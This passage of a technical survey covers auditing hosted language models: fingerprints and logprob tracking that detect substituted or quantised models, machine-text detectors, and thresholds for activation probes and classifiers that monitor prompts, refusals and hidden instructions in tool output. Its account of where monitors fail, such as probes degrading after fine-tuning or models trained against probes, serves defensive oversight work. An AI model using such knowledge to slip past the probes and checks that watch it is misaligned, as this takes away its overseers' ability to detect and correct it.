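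The auditor runs the text through a local copy of the model and compares the same 128 values. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The text fails the check if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. Runs with the stated model and prompt never had more than 28 mismatched exponents, even on different graphics cards and software. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model caused at least 125.

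Ong and colleagues therefore report no errors of either kind. They chose the thresholds from some of the same measurements, which weakens the result, though the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. Their precision test covered only a provider that runs a 16-bit model while claiming 32 bits. Providers would be more tempted to run 8 bits while claiming 16. For that case, they found only a small margin and expect reliable detection only when the hardware and software match.

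Making the fingerprint adds 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it takes 81 milliseconds. Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation offer stronger guarantees, but one such system would need about 23 days for a 2,000-token reply.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to check text that untrusted computers generated for training a reasoning model. Validators checked the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the computers generated the text, and could check a random sample of batches instead of all of them. The computers' operators didn't know which batches would be checked and lost rewards if one failed, so cheating on any batch was risky.

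A fingerprint shows that someone ran the text through the right model, but not that this model wrote it. A provider could generate replies with a small model, run them through the large one to compute valid fingerprints, and still save money, because scoring text costs less than generating it. Token-DiFR addresses this by checking how the tokens were sampled. Karvonen and colleagues also propose a fingerprint that compresses hidden states by random projection. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens and needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC, but it also can't show which model wrote the text.

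### Tests that compare only text

Without seeds or fingerprints, an auditor can still collect many replies from the provider and from the local copy and test whether the two sets come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed such a test in 2024, and Cai and colleagues tried it against providers who want to avoid detection. It computes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

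where $x$ and $x'$ are local replies, $y$ and $y'$ are the provider's, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two local replies share six tokens on average, two of the provider's also share six, but one of each share only four. The result is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. If all the replies came from one model, it would be close to 0. To see whether 4 could be chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and counts how often the result is at least as large.

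With 25 prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens, the test detected 8-bit versions of small models less than 20% of the time, and often no more than the 5% expected from false alarms alone. It did better on two 70B models, but detection fell to about 5% again when the researchers mixed the replies so that only a fifth came from the 8-bit version. A provider who mixes replies this way also gives up most of the savings, since four fifths of the requests still go to the full model. The test can also raise false alarms, because copies of the full model can differ a lot when they run on different serving software.

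Other text-only checks did no better against quantization. Earlier work cited by Cai and colleagues found that classifiers can tell different models apart by style with about 98% accuracy, but their own classifiers were only about 50% accurate at telling 8-bit versions from the originals, no better than chance. Asking a model for its name reveals the family at most, and a system prompt can change the answer. Benchmark scores barely differ, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on a standard knowledge test and its 8-bit version 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send them to the full model.

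Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, which runs the model in a sealed part of the processor and certifies what it ran. In their test on a busy server, this reduced throughput by less than 3%. Providers would have to adopt the hardware, and customers would have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider.

### Detecting a silent change with one token

Re-scoring requires the model's weights, so an auditor can't use it to verify a closed model. The auditor can still compare the model's current output with its earlier output to find out whether the model has changed.

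Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" as the prompt and request one token of output with the logprobs of the likeliest candidates. Fine-tuning or quantization usually alters nearly all of a model's weights, so the logprobs shift even on a prompt unrelated to the change. Because of rounding, they also fluctuate from one request to the next, so the auditor averages ten requests from each period and computes

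$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the two periods. If one token moves from −1.20 to −1.26 and another from −2.30 to −2.22, $S$ is 0.07. Shuffling the requests between the periods shows how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some of these versions had only one step of fine-tuning.

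| Method | AUROC | Cost per year, hourly |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking's lead over the algebra questions could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, but the difference in cost could not. Logprob tracking was also far better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas a sixteenth had to be removed for the algebra questions to detect the change, and half for Gao and colleagues' test. At $0.14 a year, the auditor sends one request an hour, so collecting the ten requests that follow a change takes ten hours.

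Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models this way for more than four months. The changes they identified included nine at the provider Fireworks, or about two per model per year. The method doesn't show whether the provider altered the model, the system prompt or only the hardware, so an alert is a reason to repeat the auditor's earlier tests. It also can't detect a substitution made before monitoring began.

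Many hosted models return no logprobs. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for border inputs, which are short prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the first token of the reply. At a very low temperature, the probabilities of nearly tied tokens are extremely sensitive to changes in the model. Suppose a change raises one of two tied logits by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 0.500 to 0.5025, which is too small a change to notice. At temperature 0.001, the softmax divides the gap by 0.001, and the probability rises to 0.99995. If one token's logit had been 3 higher than the other's from the start, the same change would have no visible effect.

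To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested. The auditor later samples the same prompts again and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. On the altered open models, this method was about as accurate as methods that use logprobs, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

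The theory assumes that the model picks at random between tied tokens. At a temperature of exactly 0, the answers probably vary because of rounding instead. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many services behave differently at 0 than at temperatures just above it, but has no explanation for this. An auditor should therefore keep the temperature the same throughout.

Both methods found changes that providers had not disclosed, but customers can also miss disclosed changes. Together AI announced in January 2026 that it would redirect requests for a 7B Mistral model to a 14B model, and programs that still used the old model's name received replies from the new one.

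### Was an unknown text written by a machine?

Sometimes the auditor has only a text, without the prompt, the settings or a claim about which model wrote it. Detectors for this case also score the text with a local model. They rely on machine-written text being more predictable on average than human writing, because language models tend to choose likely tokens.

The simplest detectors average the logprobs of the tokens, or their ranks among the alternatives. DetectGPT makes small changes to the text and measures how much its logprob falls. The fall tends to be larger for machine-written text, because the original wording already had a high logprob under the model. Fast-DetectGPT estimates this fall without rewriting the text. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity by a second measure computed from two models, to adjust for subjects that make text hard to predict whether a person or a model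 wrote it.

*DWT-Fusion* (Özdaş and Osmanoğlu, 2026) measures how the logprobs fluctuate from token to token, over short and long stretches. Its best AUROC was 0.99 on HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, but only 0.85 on M4 and 0.75 on MAGE, which mix many generators and kinds of text. A text of unknown origin is more like those in M4 and MAGE, since the auditor can't know what wrote it. These scores also come from the best of many combinations of local model and settings, so an auditor who had to choose one in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

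None of these scores can prove authorship. They measure how predictable a text is to one local model, and a person who writes a standard business letter or quotes a famous speech also produces predictable text. Editing a machine's text or generating it at a higher temperature makes it less predictable. An auditor who has the prompt, the settings and the seed can check whether a model would have chosen each of several hundred tokens, and a person would almost never match them all by accident. For an unknown text, the auditor has none of the three and can't rule out that a person wrote it.

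## Setting thresholds and keeping detectors valid in use

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, but anyone who uses one has to choose a threshold and deal with every text that scores above it. When bad texts are rare, nearly all of the texts above the threshold can be false alarms, even if the AUROC is close to 1.

### Why rare problems produce false alarms

Suppose a service sends a million replies, 100 of which are bad, and a detector finds 90% of the bad ones at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 90 bad replies and about 10,000 of the 999,900 acceptable ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged replies are bad.

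Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on the base rate $\pi$ (the share of texts that are bad), the detection rate $d$ and the false positive rate $f$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the example, the precision is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or 0.9%. If a tenth of the replies were bad, the same detector's precision would be 91%.

At a false positive rate of 0.01%, there would be only about 100 false alarms, and precision would rise to 47%, provided that the detector still found 90 of the bad replies. Usually it wouldn't, because a higher threshold also misses more bad texts. Suppose the scores of bad and acceptable texts follow two bell curves of equal width. For this case, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives

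$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $d'$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A detector that finds 90% at a false positive rate of 1% has a $d'$ of 3.61 and an AUROC of 0.995. At 0.01% it finds only 46%, so it raises 46 true alarms and 100 false ones. Finding 90% at 0.01% would take an AUROC of 0.9998. The difference between 0.995 and 0.9998 looks negligible in a table of results, but it decides whether the alarms are usable.

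### Choosing a threshold on harmless traffic

An operator can choose a threshold by first deciding what false alarm rate reviewers can handle. The operator then scores a large sample of harmless texts and sets the threshold so that only that fraction of them scores above it. Scoring texts labelled as bad then shows how many the detector finds at that threshold.

The sample has to resemble the traffic the detector will face. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process or a person. With the default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous from another prompt set, OR-Bench. An operator who had tested only ordinary instructions would underestimate how often the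 probes flag harmless requests on a service used by crime novelists.

Thresholds based on bad texts may not carry over to other datasets either. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, that threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

Even a broad public sample gives only a rough estimate of how often a detector will flag real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set two of Anthropic's systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. A trial on real traffic gives a better estimate. The researchers ran their final two-stage system for a month without letting it act on its decisions. The first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.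 Some of the flagged traffic was presumably real attacks, so the false positive rate would be lower.

Choosing a threshold from real traffic is harder because the traffic contains some bad texts. If 0.01% of messages are bad and the operator tolerates a false positive rate of 0.01%, the bad messages could take up most of the top 0.01% of scores and raise the threshold so high that the detector misses bad messages. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring texts and remove the bad ones before setting the threshold.

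Another approach is to minimise a weighted sum of error rates. Kramár and colleagues report giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. Because the weights apply to rates, how much a single error counts depends on how common attacks are. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If one message in ten is an attack, it counts as much as 0.9 false alarms. The weights therefore need to be chosen again for a service with a different base rate of attacks.

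### Tokens, messages and conversations

A false positive rate is hard to interpret unless it is specified as per token or per reply. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.01% per token would flag 4.9% of harmless 500-token replies. In a million such replies, that would be almost 49,000 false alarms, compared with 100 at a rate of 0.01% per reply.

For $n$ independent chances of a false alarm, each with probability $p$, the chance of at least one is

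$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check, it has about a 40% chance of raising at least one over ten independent checks. If the errors cluster, that chance is lower, down to 5% if they always occur together. Setting the threshold using the highest score from each harmless conversation avoids having to guess how much they cluster. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) follows a similar principle. It raises an alarm the first time a signal crosses a fixed threshold, which the researchers choose to control the monitor's risk.

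The right unit depends on the work or disruption an alarm causes. If a reviewer opens a conversation once, however many of its messages the detector flags, the operator should count conversations. If every alarm blocks a reply, replies are the better unit.

### When there are too few examples

An operator with a small sample can set the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless texts. The risk is that the sample happened to contain none of the harmless texts that score highest. The chance that all $m$ miss the top share $\alpha$ is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most $\alpha$, the operator needs

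$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses this formula to decide whether any threshold is justified. It requires 29 harmless examples for a false-alarm rate of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1%, and nearly 30,000 for 0.01%. The examples must be independent, so a thousand messages built from one template count as far fewer. They must also come from the same distribution as later traffic, which no sample size can guarantee.

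This minimum does not indicate how many bad texts the detector will find, because the highest harmless score may be above most of the bad texts' scores. More harmless examples allow a lower threshold with the same confidence. With 372 harmless requests, Gao could set the 5% threshold at the twelfth-highest score.

Estimating the detection rate also takes enough bad examples. If a detector finds 20 of 38, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 69%. A separate set of known bad texts is a more practical source of examples than random unflagged replies. In the million-reply example, the detector misses ten bad replies among about 990,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 to expect to find one.

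### Testing alarms at fixed limits

Gao's October 2026 study tested the effect of fixing the threshold before seeing the test results. It used thresholds that gave 95% confidence that at most 5% or 10% of harmless cases would raise an alarm. A detector had to find at least 80% of the bad cases at both limits.

The four targets were whether a user's message is high-stakes, whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, whether an agent will carry out an instruction hidden in a tool's output, and whether a browser agent will fail its task. The table gives the results for the main probe on hidden states alone. "Found" is the share of bad cases that raised an alarm, and "false" is the share of harmless cases that did.

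| Target | AUROC | Harmless cases for setting the threshold | 5% limit, found / false | 10% limit, found / false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes message | 0.94 | 69 | 50% / 1.0% | 65% / 2.0% |
| Refusal | 0.93 | 372 | 72% / 1.8% | 78% / 8.7% |
| Hidden instruction | 0.80 | 100 | 5% / 0% | 53% / 18.7% |
| Browser task failure | 0.87 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

None met the 80% requirement. For high-stakes messages, the small sample probably explains some of the misses. With 69 harmless cases, the 5% threshold had to be the highest harmless score, and only 1% of the harmless test cases exceeded it.

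In the hidden-instruction test, 14 of 75 harmless cases raised an alarm at the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, a result this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time, so the two sets differed in some way that affected the scores. A second probe, which averaged hidden states over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts but detected none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% false-alarm limit.

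Each of these cases combined ten attempts at the same task, so a single harmless attempt above the threshold counted as a false alarm. Gao also recalculated the results for individual attempts. Six of the ten versions had too few harmless cases to set any threshold at the 5% limit.

The probe for high-stakes messages was still useful when combined with a text classifier. Together they found 64% at the 5% limit, compared with 38% for the text classifier alone. For hidden instructions, the probe added nothing to the text classifier.

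The 80% requirement was Gao's choice, and the agent tests were small. But the false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% were high. Even 5% would mean about 50,000 false alarms in the million-reply example, and the same probes would probably find far fewer bad cases at a limit low enough for most services.

In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe for low false positive rates. Its AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.934 for the original probe, but at the 10% false positive limit it detected 81% instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original, so the method isn't reliable. Auditors choosing between probes should still compare detection rates at the intended false positive rate, using examples that aren't in the final test.

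### What must match between fitting and use

A probe's weights are fitted to the hidden states at one place in one model. If the model is altered and those states shift, the probe still returns a score, without an error message to warn the auditor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, altered the models in up to twelve ways, and ran the unchanged probes again. Repeating this with different probe subjects, layers and training samples gave 2,520 tests.

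The table combines Duan's results with measurements by Tsatsos and by Rathmayr and colleagues. A dash means that none of the three measured the loss.

| What must match | Example of a mismatch | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Median −0.04 |
| Weights | Instruction tuning or distillation | −0.015 to +0.053 |
| Numerical precision | Accidental mismatch during development | −0.02 to −0.16 |
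| Quantisation | Probe fitted before the model was compressed | Median −0.002 to −0.006 |
| Chat template | A system prompt added by default | – |
| Tokeniser | The same text split into different tokens | – |

Quantisation did little damage in Duan's 840 tests. The AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of them and never fell below 0.70. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a loss of up to 0.16 when they accidentally used probes at a different precision from the one they had fitted them at. They now use 16-bit numbers for both fitting and use, and they have not tested their released probes on quantised models. An auditor therefore can't assume from Duan's results that a change of precision is harmless. Changing the machine may matter less. When Rathmayr and colleagues recorded the test answers' hidden states on a rented machine, the AUROC was the same to four decimals.

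Small differences in formatting can change the tokens. Rathmayr and colleagues put a space before each answer so that the tokenizer splits it as it did in training. A chat template can also add tokens, for example by inserting a default system prompt. The auditor can check both the template and the tokenizer by running a few hundred reference texts through the program used for fitting and the one used for auditing. The two should produce identical lists of token IDs.

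Layer numbers can also cause mistakes. The list of hidden states that Transformers returns puts the embeddings before the first layer's output. Tsatsos drops the embeddings and counts the layers from zero, so "layer 17" is the output of the eighteenth layer. A script that keeps the embeddings would use the seventeenth layer instead. Comparing the script's hidden states for the reference texts with saved ones catches this error, as well as a wrong precision or a changed model. The values need only match closely, since rounding can cause small differences.

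### What fine-tuning and upgrades do to a probe

Fine-tuning did much more damage than quantisation. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of Duan's tests and ended below 0.70 in 14%. With QLoRA, which fine-tunes a model already compressed to 4 bits, it fell by that much in 54% of the tests. Merging the LoRA matrices into the model's weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in the model rather than the way it was served.

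How often performance fell also depended on the probe's subject. Across all alterations, including quantisation, performance fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes messages and 8% for a probe trained on XSTest. Two of the three LoRA versions were trained for safety or privacy, which may partly explain why detection of personal data suffered most.

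A detector can lose many detections even when its AUROC falls only slightly. For high-stakes messages, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the share detected at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. The 12-point figure is rough because each test had at most about 150 harmless texts, so a 1% false positive rate allowed only one or two false positives.

Fine-tuning usually moved the information the probe relied on without removing it. In a sample of tests, new probes trained on the altered model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired old probes without new labels by running the same unlabelled texts through both versions of the model and fitting a matrix $A$ that turns the new hidden states into approximations of the old ones. The unchanged probe then scores $A h_{\text{new}}$.

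This worked in all 111 tests that needed repair, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70. The probes for personal data had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and recovered nearly all of it. The repair requires the old model, or at least its hidden states for a set of reference texts, so one of them is worth keeping. A repaired probe's threshold also needs to be checked again, because recovering the AUROC doesn't guarantee the old false positive rate.

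Tsatsos found much less damage from upgrades. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on answers written by its R1 model. The probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe can still work after such a rotation because changes in the hidden states at right angles to its weights don't affect its score.

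The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos trained on XSTest, which was also the source of the most stable probe in Duan's study. His result is therefore weak evidence that a probe for personal data would keep working after a model upgrade. The threshold also became less reliable even where the AUROC held steady. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled reasoning models at the same threshold.

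Training a model against a probe, as Goodfire did, makes that probe's scores harder to trust. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests two remedies: continuing to train the probe as the model changes, and fitting a new probe after each update.

An observer model avoids some of these problems because the auditor decides when to replace it. The provider can upgrade the hosted model without changing the observer's weights, though the new model's text may contain different errors. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that recording the training data's hidden states again with a new observer takes less than an hour on a data-centre graphics card. Choosing a layer takes extra work if the new observer belongs to an unfamiliar model family.

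### How much space the signals take

Take a model with 80 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers, and two bytes per number. One token's hidden states at all layers take

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 1.3 MB. A single layer takes 16 KB. The table extends this to replies of 500 tokens, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and four bytes each for a token ID and a logprob.

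| Data kept | Per token | Per reply | Per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, all layers | 1.3 MB | 655 MB | 655 TB |
| Hidden states, one layer | 16 KB | 8.2 MB | 8.2 TB |
| Hidden states, one layer, averaged over the reply | – | 16 KB | 16 GB |
| All logits, at two bytes each | 256 KB | 128 MB | 128 TB |
| Token IDs and their logprobs | 8 bytes | 4 KB | 4 GB |

Few auditors need to store all the hidden states, because they can recompute them from the token IDs with the same model. It is usually enough to store the probe's scores for all replies and one layer's hidden states for the flagged ones. An average of a reply's hidden states takes up little space, but auditors can't use it to find which token caused an alarm or to run a probe that scores single tokens.

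The size of hidden states also limits what others can verify. Rathmayr and colleagues couldn't release their training hidden states because they were too large, so they published the probabilities their probes assigned to each answer instead. Other researchers can recalculate the AUROC from those probabilities but can't refit the probes from the released files.

### What an audit log should keep

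Someone who wants to reproduce a finding later has to run the same tokens through the same model and apply the same probe and threshold. The log should therefore contain:

- the exact token IDs, including the system instructions and template marks, with the generation settings and seed
- hashes of the model's weights and tokeniser, with the precision, the quantisation method, the software versions and the hardware
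- the probe's weights and any scaling constants, its layer and how that layer was counted, the token positions and the pooling rule
- the threshold, the data behind it, the unit it applies to, and whether a score equal to the threshold raises an alarm
- the score, the alarm decision and the reviewer's verdict, including runs that failed

A hash is a short string computed from a file that changes if the file changes. An auditor can use it to confirm that a copy of the model is the right one but can't rebuild the model from it, so the auditor must keep the weights too.

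Details that seem trivial can matter. Gao's first program raised an alarm even when a score only equalled the threshold, which the confidence calculation doesn't allow. Gao corrected this after the test and reported that no decision changed. Others can check this only because the scores were saved. Tsatsos didn't pin the version of the Transformers library for his runs and could only look up afterwards which version the service was using.

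Saved scores are enough to check only part of a finding. Gao's replay recalculates the published results from them without recording the hidden states again or rerunning the agents, so it would reveal a mistake in the arithmetic but not in how the scores were produced.

A log this complete is also a copy of people's conversations. Token IDs are no safer than plain text, because anyone with the tokeniser can turn them back into words. Hidden states aren't anonymous either, because probes can detect personal data in them and natural language autoencoders can describe their contents in words. Gao recommends controlling who can read the logs and keeping as little data as possible for as short a time as possible.

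An operator could keep scores for every message but full text only for messages that trigger an alarm and a small random sample, each with a deletion date. Redacting names before storage protects people better, but it changes the tokens and therefore the scores, so the auditor can no longer reproduce the original result exactly. If the text is deleted, the auditor can't reproduce the result at all. The operator therefore has to decide how long a finding should be open to challenge and keep the text it is based on until then.
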